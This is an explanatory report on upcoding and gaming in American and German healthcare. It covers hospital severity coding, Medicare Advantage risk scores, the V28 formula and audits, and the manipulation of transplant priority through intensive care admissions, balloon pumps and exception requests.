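Medicare replaced the pairs in 2007 with groups of up to three severity levels. Crespin and four co-authors studied almost 38 million hospital stays under this system, covering all types of insurance in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Stays at the highest severity level rose 41 percent, from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, while the average length of all stays remained at 4.9 days.

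To estimate how much of the rise was coding, the researchers predicted how hospitals would have labelled later patients under their 2011 habits. For each of 239 base groups, they estimated how the chance of a top label in 2011 depended on the hospital and on the patient's age, sex, race, insurance, earlier health and length of stay. They then applied that relationship to patients in later years. The diagnosis coding system changed during this period, so they had to set a new baseline in 2016 and assume that upcoding had not changed between 2015 and 2016.

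On these assumptions, top-level stays would have risen by 13 percent, to 19.4 per 1,000 residents. Patient characteristics cannot explain the other two-thirds or so of the actual increase. Crespin and co-authors associate this unexplained part with $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

They call their estimate an upper bound, because billing data contain no test results and patients may have become sicker in ways the data do not show. But the true share could also be above two-thirds, because their measure of earlier health is itself built from recorded diagnoses. That measure rose by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals were recording these conditions more fully too, the model would count some of the change in coding as a change in health. The conditions in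 the measure overlap little with those that raise the price, which limits the problem, but a hospital that documents one kind of condition more thoroughly probably does the same for others.

The use of some codes rose much too fast for illness to be the main cause. The share of heart failure stays with a secondary code for a sudden worsening of a long-standing form of heart failure in which the heart does not relax properly rose from 2.7 percent in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. Over the same period, the share of pneumonia stays with a code for acute respiratory failure with low blood oxygen rose from 9.0 to 16.7 percent. Hospitals must have changed how they described patients, although the new descriptions may have been correct.

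By 2019 the extra upcoding since 2011 amounted to 7.6 percent of Medicare stays and 5.5 percent of privately insured ones. Payment alone does not explain this difference. Private insurers paid hospitals about 2.4 times what Medicare paid, so a top label was generally worth more on a privately insured patient. Private insurers may check bills more closely, and Medicare patients are older and tend to have more conditions that a hospital could record.

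The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, rejected the word "upcoding" and said that hospitals were practising "correct coding". It pointed out that healthier patients had shifted to outpatient care, so those still admitted to hospital were sicker on average. The federation has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the shift did occur.

The movement of mild cases out of the hospital would not explain the 41 percent, however. It raises severe cases' share of the remaining stays but not their number, and Crespin and co-authors found that the number of severe stays per 1,000 residents rose. To explain that rise, FAH would need to show that more people had become seriously ill, or that hospitals had earlier failed to record how ill patients were. The second explanation is quite plausible, and the study does not rule it out, because its definition of upcoding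 includes any systematic move towards higher severity labels, even if the labels are accurate.

### Better records or inflated bills?

Gowrisankaran and colleagues tried to separate the two. In their model, a hospital gives a patient the top label if the extra payment exceeds the cost of doing so. They call it bill inflation when the patient does not qualify, and the cost is then mainly the risk of penalties and disgrace. When the patient does qualify, the cost is the work of finding and documenting the evidence, and the hospital leaves a true complication off the bill if that work costs more than it brings in. A higher price should produce more top labels in both cases, so the response that Dafny measured does not distinguish between them.

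They looked instead at what happened when documentation became harder. Before the 2007 reform, many chronic diseases counted as complications. Afterwards, a hospital usually had to document a new acute illness or a sudden worsening of the chronic one. Of the patients treated in 2006, 77.7 percent had a complication under the old criteria, but only 40.3 percent would have had one under the new ones. Hospitals with electronic records could supply the extra detail more easily because their systems prompted doctors for it and carried diagnoses from one note to the next.

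The 2019 version of the study compared 1,696 hospitals that had electronic records by 2006 with 325 that still had none at the end of 2009. After the reform, the share of patients with a top label rose by 1.64 percentage points at the hospitals with electronic records relative to those without. The rise was abrupt, with no similar change in the distance patients travelled or the number of procedures they received, so the mix of patients probably did not change suddenly. The rise occurred only among patients who did not have surgery, whose doctors use electronic records more than surgeons do. In a later version, Gowrisankaran and colleagues reduce the estimate to 1.25 points.

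This shows that the effort needed to document a complication affects the label, but a system that makes real complications easier to document does the same for doubtful ones. A better test uses a rule from October 2008, under which Medicare stopped paying extra for certain preventable complications that patients acquired in hospital, such as infections from urinary catheters. A hospital that cared only about revenue would have hidden these, but hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of them. Among patients with a condition on Medicare's list, the share whose condition was reported as acquired in hospital rose by 2.1 percentage points more at these hospitals than at others, against an average of 6.45 percent. This was mainly because hospitals with electronic records less often left blank the field stating whether the patient had arrived with the condition.

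I̶t is good evidence that easier documentation can bring out facts that cost a hospital money.

It is weaker evidence about the diagnoses that increase payment. These penalised events appeared in only about 0.3 percent of stays, and a hospital could report them honestly while overusing the far more common codes that raise its income.

They also repeated Dafny's test of whether hospitals respond to the gap in payment. Before the reform, each extra unit of weight in the gap, worth roughly $3,000 to $7,500 depending on the area, was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the share of top labels. Dafny's estimates for 1988 correspond to 8 to 11 points per unit. Hospitals may not have noticed the routine yearly price changes of 2005–07, whereas the 1988 change was large and sudden.

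After the reform, the estimated response was negative, at about −2.4 points. The 2019 version treats this as evidence against bill inflation, but the margin of error, about −5.5 to +0.7, includes the small positive response from before the reform. Hospitals may have stopped responding to price, or the data may be too noisy to show that they still did. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018), a preliminary conference abstract, reports that larger payment gaps were associated with higher weights after 2007. The later version by Gowrisankaran and colleagues makes a weaker claim than the first, suggesting only that hospitals base their coding less on revenue than they used to.

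According to the 2019 estimate, Medicare would pay about $1.04 billion more a year if every hospital coded like the early adopters of electronic records, even if all of that coding were honest. Most of the hospitals in that comparison already had electronic records before 2007, so the later spread of these records can explain only part of the rise that Crespin and co-authors measured. Even if every hospital had gained the full 1.64 points after 2011, that would be only about a fifth of the 7.6-point rise for Medicare patients. This comparison is rough because electronic records have probably become better at finding billable diagnoses since then.

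Fuller recording is a much less plausible explanation for the German birth weights that Jürges and Köberlein studied. Hospitals can start recording malnutrition or mild heart conditions that they had overlooked for years, but they already weighed premature babies before the payment thresholds existed. The surplus of reported weights just under the thresholds therefore most likely comes from staff writing down the wrong weight. This is strong evidence that medical staff will misreport a plain measurement when payment depends on it, but the study doesn't measure how often American hospitals misreport diagnoses, which involve more judgement.

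AI tools that draft clinical notes and suggest codes should make documentation still easier, and so raise recorded severity where hospitals adopt them. As with electronic records, no one could tell from the rise alone whether the added diagnoses were true. Recoding the charts, as Carter and colleagues did, would also become a weaker check, because an auditor compares the code with the chart. If the same software helped to write both, they will tend to agree even when the patient never had the condition. The auditor would need evidence that the software did not produce, such as laboratory results or a new examination of the patient.

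## Do private Medicare insurers' risk scores overstate how ill their members are?

A private insurer that records another diagnosis for a Medicare member can collect more every month of the following year, whereas a hospital that records another complication gains only on the bill for that stay. More than half of eligible people now get their Medicare cover from private insurers through a programme called Medicare Advantage, which had 34.9 million members in 2025. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026. MedPAC estimates that the same people would have cost $76 billion less in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

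The diagnoses that insurers record account for less than a third of that difference. Most of the rest arises because people who join private plans tend to use less care than others with the same diagnoses. That would raise Medicare's costs even if insurers recorded illness exactly as traditional Medicare does.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

Medicare pays an insurer a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid, which is the amount it would need to cover a member of average cost. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark, the most it will pay in that county. Nearly all bids are below the benchmark, and the base rate is then the bid plus a share of the difference, usually 65 or 70 percent. For example, an insurer that bids $870 a month against a benchmark of $1,070 gets its bid plus 65 percent of the $200 difference, for a base rate of $1,000.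 The extra $130 is a rebate, which pays mostly for benefits that traditional Medicare lacks, such as dental care and lower charges. These benefits help the insurer attract members.

The risk score is the member's expected cost relative to the average person in traditional Medicare. It starts from age, sex and a few other facts, such as disability. The insurer sends CMS the diagnoses from the member's medical visits, and CMS sorts some of them into condition categories, which are groups of related illnesses with similar treatment costs. Each category adds a fixed amount to the score, but some diseases have several categories, and only the most severe one on a member's record counts. Chronic kidney disease, for example, has four. Diagnoses outside these categories add nothing.

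CMS uses one year's diagnoses to set the next year's payment, so an insurer is paid for a member's diabetes each year only if someone recorded it the year before. The diagnosis must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit (a video call qualifies), and the medical record must support it.

Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month and a member's score is 1.0. Recording a condition that adds 0.3 to the score raises the monthly payment by $300. Congress expects private insurers to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, so it requires CMS to reduce all private scores by at least 5.9 percent. After this cut, the insurer receives $941 without the condition and $1,223 with it, so the diagnosis still adds $282 a month, or nearly $3,400 a year. The cut lowers payments to every insurer but leaves 94 percent of the reward for adding a diagnosis. CMS could make a larger cut but never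 has.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, gives an example using the formula's actual values. A 73-year-old man has diabetes and heart failure, and his insurer would receive $12,000 a year for an average member. The insurer reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which adds 0.186 to his score. After the 5.9 percent cut and a routine adjustment that keeps the average score at 1, the addition raises the insurer's payment for the year from $10,943 to $12,911, whether or not anyone treats the obesity.

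### Where the extra diagnoses come from

Doctors in traditional Medicare only have to record the diagnoses that justify the service they bill for. Many real conditions therefore never appear in the claims data, and most doctors would gain nothing by adding them.

Private insurers can ask doctors to record more diagnoses, but they also look for diagnoses themselves. In a chart review, the insurer searches a member's medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for conditions missing from the information the doctor sent. KFF found that these reviews added diagnoses that raised the payment for one in six members. The other main source of added diagnoses is the health risk assessment, in which the insurer has someone ask members about their health. Members often get a reward for taking part. A nurse may visit the member at home and do a physical exam. The insurer can report the conditions found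 this way even if nobody treats them that year.

A home health assessment can uncover an illness that needs treatment, but CBPP's *Medicare Advantage upcoding overpayments require attention* says that some insurers use these assessments more to collect diagnoses than to improve care. CAHPR (2025), a research centre at Brown University, summarises a study in which 44.4 percent of members had at least one assessment. The assessments raised condition-based scores by an average of 12.8 percent and increased payments by up to $12 billion a year. Insurers that gained more from them tended to have higher profit margins and lower quality ratings, which is evidence against the idea that the assessments mainly serve to improve care.

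According to Arnold Ventures (2026), MedPAC attributes about half of insurers' extra coding to chart reviews and health risk assessments. The other half presumably comes from ordinary visits, where doctors record more diagnoses for private insurers than for traditional Medicare. Arnold Ventures is a philanthropic organisation that wants tighter payment rules, and it helped fund KFF's analysis.

### Why a true diagnosis can still overstate the cost

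CMS uses the claims of people in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each condition adds to costs, then applies those estimates to private insurers' members. According to *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, the core assumption is that a private member with a given set of diagnoses is as ill as a comparable person in traditional Medicare.

Suppose 20 in every 100 people have poor circulation in their legs, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it only for the ten worst affected. Those ten each cost $4,000 a year more than other people, so the formula pays about $4,000 for the diagnosis. A private insurer examines its members more thoroughly and records all 20 cases. If the ten people with milder cases each cost only $500 more, Medicare overpays by about $3,500 for each of them, even though every diagnosis is correct.

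When hospitals record milder cases, recalibration eventually lowers the price. Private insurers' additional diagnoses don't lower it, however many mild cases they include, because they never enter the data CMS uses to estimate the formula.

Coding intensity means how many diagnoses are recorded for patients of the same health, so it covers more than false claims. MedPAC includes both thorough documentation and fraud in its estimates and says the available data often do not allow it to separate the causes. Its estimates of how far scores overstate expected costs therefore do not show how many members lack the illnesses on their records.

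### How much more do private insurers record?

Nobody can observe the same person in both private and traditional Medicare at once, and comparing the two programmes' average scores would mix differences in coding with real differences in health. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by studying the average score of everyone in a market, across both programmes. For example, if a market's residents would average 1.0 under traditional coding and joining a private plan adds 0.10 to anyone's score, the market average is 1.02 when private insurers cover 20 percent of residents and 1.04 when they cover 40 percent. Whether healthy or ill people switch makes no difference, because switching does not change how healthy the market is as a whole.

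In the working-paper version, Geruso and Layton (2015) found that average scores rose as private insurers gained market share, and that declining health did not explain the rise. They estimated that private members' diagnosis-based scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people's scores would have been in traditional Medicare. The estimate would be biased if people's health worsened for other reasons in the same places and years in which private insurance grew. But the method accounts well for differences between people who choose private plans and those who don't.

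UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that risk scores were highest in the plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned plans. Geruso and Layton suggest that insurers want more coding than independent doctors have reason to provide, since the insurer receives the higher payment while the doctor does the paperwork. Insurers can address this by buying the practice. Sending nurses to members' homes may also help, because the study that CAHPR describes found that less integrated insurers gained more from health risk assessments.

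Integration does not always lead to heavy coding, however. Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with its own hospitals and doctors, had lower scores than the industry average in a study reported by AJMC (2025). The study, *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), covered 697 contracts offered by 193 insurers and estimated that the average score in 2021 was 0.19 higher than it would have been under traditional Medicare's coding practices. This brought insurers an additional $33 billion, of which 42 percent went to UnitedHealth Group.

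Estimates for other years also differ widely between insurers. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) put the average excess in 2014 at 8.4 percent, ranging from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers. For 2024, MedPAC estimates an average of about 14 percent, with eight organisations above 20 percent.

The 5.9 percent cut is much too small for some of these insurers and too large for others. An insurer has to raise its scores by about 6.3 percent to offset the cut. For a member whose diagnoses justify $1,000, an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare receives $941, while one that scores the member 20 percent higher receives $1,129. The second insurer can spend much of the difference on dental care or lower charges to attract members from the first.

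HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs* quotes Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, as saying that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game". He noted that insurers must code aggressively to stay competitive, the same pressure that hospitals face in the two-tier model. Insurers seem to have responded to these incentives. In 2014 about 32 percent of members belonged to plans that coded no more than Medicare's cut allowed for, compared with 16 percent in 2024 by MedPAC's estimate. The two estimates use different methods, so the actual fall may have been somewhat smaller.

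### Keeping coding and selection apart

Two 75-year-old women have the same diagnoses and the same risk score, 1.0. One sees a doctor whenever something hurts and would cost traditional Medicare $1,200 a month, while the other avoids doctors and would cost $800. The score is accurate for the group, because such women cost $1,000 on average. But if women like the second are more likely to join private plans, Medicare pays insurers $1,000 a month for members who would have cost it $800.

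This is favourable selection, in which an insurer enrols people who cost less than their risk scores predict. It can happen without anyone gaming the score. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the woman's record, and deleting doubtful diagnoses would not remove the selection. Some of it comes from members' own habits, and some from benefits that appeal less to people whose scores understate their costs.

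MedPAC first compares payments to private insurers with what traditional Medicare spends on people in the same county with the same risk scores. It then adds the effects of coding and selection, because both make the scores predict poorly what private members would have cost in traditional Medicare.

| Part of MedPAC's estimate for 2026 | Effect on payments, relative to traditional Medicare | Amount |
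|---|---|---|
| Before coding and selection | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Extra coding that remains after the 5.9% cut | +4% | +$22 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

Coding makes private members' scores about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare before the cut, and about 4 percent higher after it. Coding is therefore the smaller of the two problems in 2026, though it gets most of the attention.

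MedPAC calls its selection estimate reasonably robust, and KFF reports that the estimate has stayed between 9 and 11 percent for years. Researchers can see how much people spent in traditional Medicare before they switched to a private plan, but people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible have no such history. MedPAC therefore assumes, in a step that is open to question, that selection is equally strong among members of both groups who joined in the same year and are alike in whether they later died. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* reaches a different estimate, and argues that differences between the groups' characteristics can change the result substantially.

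Much of the $76 billion pays for the extra benefits that attract members, rather than going to the insurers as profit. People in traditional Medicare help fund those benefits without receiving them, because the higher spending raises everyone's premium for doctors' services. MedPAC estimates the increase at about $175 a year.

### The new formula of 2024–26

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new version of the risk formula. V28 removed roughly 2,000 diagnosis codes that seemed especially easy to use strategically, according to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026). CMS also narrowed some condition categories, including vascular disease, a diagnosis insurers had often added through chart reviews.

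Geruso had similarly urged regulators in 2015 to give less weight in the formula to the conditions most open to manipulation, and Frankel and Kartik's model supports the same advice. V28 reduced the weight of many codes to zero. Unlike the 5.9 percent cut, this removes the reward for recording those diagnoses, and it costs heavy coders more than light ones.

MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. In its 2026 report, it also lowered its estimate of coding intensity for 2025 from 16.4 to 12.5 percent (both before the cut), according to *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, by Correa and Patil of Georgetown University. V28 explains only part of this revision. The earlier figure was a projection from 2023 data, and the 2024 data showed that scores had been growing more slowly than MedPAC had assumed, which Correa and Patil describe as a dominant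 factor.

Members have so far been largely spared the cost of more accurate risk scores, despite warnings that they would bear it. MedPAC finds that insurers lowered their bids and that the average rebate rose to a record $222 per member per month in 2026. According to an analysis that KFF cites, insurers passed on only 17 to 24 percent of the expected revenue loss to members in the first two years of V28, through higher charges or fewer benefits. Earlier studies of payment cuts had found that about half was passed on.

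It is less certain that the improvement will last. MedPAC estimated that the excess remaining after the 5.9 percent cut was 2 percent in 2016, about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, and about 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. V28 has brought it back to 4 percent. Correa and Patil say that insurers adapted to the cut by using technology and better coding methods, and that companies already sell training and AI software for V28.

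MedPAC's projections imply that, apart from the effect of V28, the excess is growing by roughly 1 point a year. Its estimate before the cut falls 4 points, from about 14 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent in 2026, but two further years of V28 should have removed nearly 6. At that rate of growth, the excess would be back near its peak about six years after the phase-in ended. This is only an extrapolation, and MedPAC (2026), in a conference presentation, cautions only that coding may change as insurers adapt.

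### The dispute over the size of the problem

Early in 2026, CMS officials published a much lower figure. *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*, by Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, scored diagnoses from 2022 with V28, which was not yet in force that year. According to Adler and colleagues' summary, the new formula would have roughly halved the coding difference, leaving an excess of only 1.5 to 2 percent after the 5.9 percent reduction.

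The industry quickly cited this result. Buck (2026) wrote in *MedPAC*, a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, that coding intensity was "in reality much smaller than MedPAC represents", at 1.5 to 2 percent instead of 10. But the 10 percent is an estimate of what Medicare actually overpaid under the old formula, while the 1.5 to 2 percent is what it would have overpaid if V28 had already been in force and nobody had changed their coding in response. The officials' result therefore supports V28 without contradicting MedPAC's account of the earlier overpayment.

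MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026 is the better comparison, and the gap is small. KFF points out that coding intensity usually grows and that the two estimates are four years apart. Going from 1.5 or 2 percent in 2022 to 4 percent in 2026 would require a rise of 0.5 to 0.6 points a year, which is less than the growth in MedPAC's projections. Adler and colleagues add that the officials' calculation probably overstates V28's real effect because it leaves out insurers' responses, but they still consider it a useful benchmark for measuring those responses.

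AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made an earlier and weaker argument in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025). It claimed that CMS had in effect rejected MedPAC's figures by keeping the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9 percent for 2026. But CMS has kept to the minimum every year, including those in which the excess was growing fastest, so that choice is poor evidence about how much insurers code.

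Critics have a stronger case when they say that MedPAC's estimates depend on its methods. Buck cites an industry report which found that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayment for 2024, with no change in the programme itself. The 2025 coding estimate was also revised by almost 4 points, which shows how uncertain a projection can be.

MedPAC's method of measuring coding also has a limitation. It attributes to coding any difference in scores between private members and people in traditional Medicare with similar demographic characteristics. It therefore overstates coding if private members are really sicker than those characteristics suggest, and understates it if they are healthier. Geruso and Layton used a method without this weakness and also found a substantial excess, though for earlier years and an older formula.

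The evidence that private insurers' scores overstate costs is strong, since even the CMS officials found some excess left after V28 and the cut. About 4 percent is a reasonable estimate of the excess for 2026, but it is projected from 2024 data and could easily be a couple of percentage points too high or too low.

### Audits and the limits on chart reviews

CMS checks insurers' diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation audits. Auditors take a small sample of members from a contract, look for each diagnosis in the medical records and estimate how much Medicare overpaid for diagnoses the records don't support. MedPAC describes these audits as limited so far. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* notes recent efforts to expand them and examines ranking contracts by coding intensity so that auditors can start with the highest-ranked ones.

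The HHS Office of Inspector General has carried out similar audits of at least 30 contracts, and MedPAC reports that the records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses the auditors checked. In one audited group, members had an acute stroke recorded at a doctor's visit but no hospital treatment for one, and the diagnosis was wrong in 96 percent of cases. Most of these patients had probably had a stroke in the past, and a history of stroke adds nothing to the score.

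The inspectors picked diagnoses they already suspected, as in the malnutrition audits in hospitals, so the 70 percent figure does not apply to insurers' coding in general. It does suggest that auditors can find many errors with little effort if they know where to look. For example, a computer can easily flag a stroke that appears in one doctor's notes and nowhere else.

Even a complete audit would leave much of the overpayment in place, because auditors reject only diagnoses that the record does not support. They have no reason to reject a mild case of poor circulation that a nurse found and documented correctly, even though Medicare pays too much for it.

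CMS has therefore also restricted where diagnoses can come from. From 2027 it will ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds through a chart review without linking them to a particular medical visit. CMS proposed the rule in its advance notice for 2027 and has since finalised it. The agency expects the rule to lower payments by about 1.5 percent, and Correa and Patil estimate a net saving of $7.12 billion in the first year.

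KFF gives several reasons to expect a smaller effect from the rule. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022, and V28 has since removed or narrowed some of the most common ones. Insurers can also work harder to link each review to a visit, so that the diagnosis counts again. The rule does not restrict health risk assessments.

MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that Medicare stop paying for diagnoses from health risk assessments and use two years of diagnoses in the formula. Using two years would help because a chronic condition that a doctor in traditional Medicare forgot to record one year would often appear in the other. MedPAC would then set the cut high enough to offset any remaining difference.

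Another proposal is to replace the uniform 5.9 percent cut with larger cuts for insurers that have coded more heavily in the past. This would stop penalising the insurers that code least. It would also weaken the incentive to add diagnoses, because an insurer that added them this year could face a larger cut in later years.

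## What happens when the label decides who is treated, or how good a provider looks?

When a transplant centre inflates a label, another patient loses a place in the queue, whereas a hospital or insurer that inflates one costs the payer money. Snyder (2010) reports in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* that in the early 2000s American surgeons were transplanting more than 5,000 livers a year while over 2,000 people a year died waiting for one.

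### Livers and intensive care

Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all other local patients waiting for a liver transplant. A coarse clinical score and time spent waiting determined the order among the rest. A centre could therefore move a patient up the list by admitting them to intensive care. In the best-known case, some patients whom the University of Illinois centre had listed as being in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. Medicare fined the university $2 million.

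On 1 March 2002 the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) replaced these rules. It combines blood levels of bilirubin and creatinine with a measure of how slowly the blood clots. A higher score means a higher risk of dying without a transplant. Being in intensive care and time spent waiting no longer counted.

Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after it. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell abruptly, from 24.4 to 13.4 percent, even though recipients were getting sicker. Their average MELD score, which Snyder could also calculate for the earlier patients, rose from 18.3 to 20.0. If doctors had been using intensive care only for patients who needed it, the new rules should have made little difference to the share who came from there.

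The fall was much larger where centres competed. Livers donated in an area are offered first to the centres there, so a centre with no local rival has less to gain by moving its patients up the waiting list. Of the 50 areas, 23 had only one centre.

| | Areas with one centre | Areas with several centres |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, before | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients from intensive care, after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
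| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, intensive-care patients in the competitive areas were also healthier than those elsewhere. That difference disappeared afterwards, although some of Snyder's estimates of it lose statistical significance when he adds more controls. He warns that his results do not prove competition caused the gaming, because areas with many centres may differ in other ways.

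It is less clear that sicker patients lost livers. If centres had moved healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, recipients should have become sicker after the reform, especially in the competitive areas. Snyder found no such pattern. By his main estimate, each additional centre raised the average score by at most 0.66 points. He infers that rival centres each moved their own sickest patients into intensive care, so the moves roughly cancelled out.

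However, some patients could have lost out without any change in the average. A patient whose centre refused to game the classification could have lost a liver to an equally sick patient at a nearby centre that did. The unnecessary intensive care was also wasteful in itself.

### False urgency in Germany

Blood values are harder to manipulate than the choice of ward, but someone still has to report them. Germany adopted MELD in 2006, and in 2012 several centres were found to have made patients on the waiting list look more urgent than they were (*Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers*).

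A false report of dialysis could also raise the score, without anyone tampering with a blood sample. Dialysis changes the level of creatinine in the blood, so the rules set creatinine at 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week, according to *Experiences from six years*. The standard formula adds 9.57 × ln(creatinine) points, so reporting dialysis for a patient with a normal level of 1.0 adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points. That would lift a patient from 15 to 28, the median score of German recipients in 2015 according to Ritschl, in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*.

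Patients with truthful scores lost out. Because only some centres falsified their reports, the moves would not have cancelled out as they seem to have done in American cities. Organ donation in Germany also fell, from around 14 donors per million people in 2011 to 10.4 in 2015, which hurt everyone on the list. The timing alone does not establish that the scandal caused this fall.

### Hearts since 2018

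Clearer rules were an early success in American heart allocation. *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage gaming* (2004) found that transplant centres with more competitors listed more patients in the most severe category, and that this link faded after a 1999 reform clarified the criteria.

The heart reform of October 2018 replaced three tiers with six. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, the old top tier had become crowded with patients of very different urgency, and centres increasingly relied on requests for exceptions. The new tiers depended heavily on which device was supporting the patient, so a treatment decision could still raise a patient's priority, which the liver reform had prevented. A balloon pump, a temporary device placed in the aorta to help the heart, now put a patient in status 2, the second-highest tier. Stable patients with a durable pump, which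 is implanted and lets them live at home, fell from the second-highest of the old tiers to status 4.

Four months before the change, OPTN (2018), the network responsible for American organ allocation, noted in an ethics paper concerns from the public consultation that centres could use cardiac devices to manipulate priority.

The share of patients with a balloon pump while they waited then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent, according to figures cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026). A change in medical opinion about the pumps is unlikely to explain the rise, because new medical evidence should have influenced all hospitals. Among patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood, transplant centres increased their use of temporary devices from 25 to 43 percent, while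 hospitals that do not perform transplants made no change, according to CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock*. The study covered only 14 centres, as Physician's Weekly notes, but its design is much better than a before-and-after count.

Unlike an upcoded hospital bill, the label here is accurate, because the patient does have a balloon pump. Dafny found that hospitals changed their codes with little change in care, whereas transplant centres changed the care itself. This puts patients at risk, since balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to abdominal organs.

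### Exceptions that come before the review

A centre can also request a status for a patient who does not meet its criteria, by arguing that the patient's case is equally urgent. The 2018 reform was partly meant to make these exceptions rarer. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports that they grew to between 30 and 40 percent of listings. Centres ranged from making no requests to making one for every patient.

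The patient gets the higher status as soon as the centre submits a request, and a regional board reviews the request later. Between October 2018 and May 2025, centres made requests for 11,508 patients. The paperwork took a median of three days to reach the boards, and by then 3,007 of the patients had already received a new heart. The boards approved 96.9 percent of all requests.

The board later refused the requests of 174 of the patients who received a heart this early. Of the 86 who had held status 2, 67 would otherwise have been in status 4 or 6. Ahn and colleagues traced the offers for 163 of the hearts and counted 11,374 candidates whom the recipients had moved ahead of.

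That number overstates the harm, because each heart could have gone to only one other person. At most 163 hearts went to someone other than the person the rules would have chosen. About a third of the overtaken candidates received a heart within six weeks, while 1.4 percent died or became too ill for a transplant. Some of those would have died or become too ill anyway. However, the count leaves out any unjustified requests that the boards approved.

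Approved exception requests may overstate urgency. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that, in statuses 1 and 2, patients with exceptions died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria. The study still concluded that their placement was roughly right, because they died much more often than patients in the lower tiers. With only six tiers, some patients will fit none of them well.

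Reviewing requests before granting them seems feasible. An earlier version of the study by Ahn and colleagues, *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (2025), notes that a national board has done this for livers since 2019. Decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. Heart patients could probably wait a few days too, since only about 1 percent died or deteriorated too far before the board received their request.

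### The clinical defence

Transplant doctors accused of gaming have a serious defence, which is that they owe their loyalty to the patient in front of them. In an account published by the American broadcaster KPBS (2016), a doctor asks whether to move a patient into intensive care, insert a catheter and raise the medication, all without medical need, so that the patient reaches the top tier. The American Medical Association says that a physician must do everything possible for the individual patient. If other centres escalate treatment, a doctor who refuses may leave a patient waiting longer. But the doctor also calls the list a zero-sum game, and Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, weigh the benefit to one recipient against the possibly greater good of a different allocation.

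The defence is strongest where the tiers fit patients badly. Some patients have hearts that are too stiff, too thick or malformed since birth. The devices that earn priority generally do little for them, so critics feared that the new system would put them at a disadvantage. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. Their access to transplants improved, and their short-term results were no worse. As with the German newborns whose recorded weights understated their size, manipulation may have corrected an error in the classification, but here the correction required an invasive device.

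Defenders can also point to outcomes. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients before and after the reform, excluding those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Balloon pump use rose from 12 to 42 percent. Waiting time fell from 71 days to 19, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19 to 7 percent, and three-year survival after transplant stayed at about 85 percent.

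This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it does not show that the pumps saved lives. The reform also allowed hearts to be shared over longer distances. If doctors use pumps to move healthier patients into the high tiers, the death rate in those tiers will fall even if nobody is better off.

Stable patients with durable pumps have most clearly lost out. The reform itself lowered their status, and every patient who reaches status 2 with a balloon pump moves ahead of them. OPTN has since approved a rule that raises them to status 3 after six years on the pump and to status 2 after eight. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports that many patients and transplant programmes objected that this is too long to wait, since the devices can cause complications. Women may have lost out too. The University of Michigan's *Does the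 new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* says that the use of some pumps rose as much as fivefold, and notably more among men.

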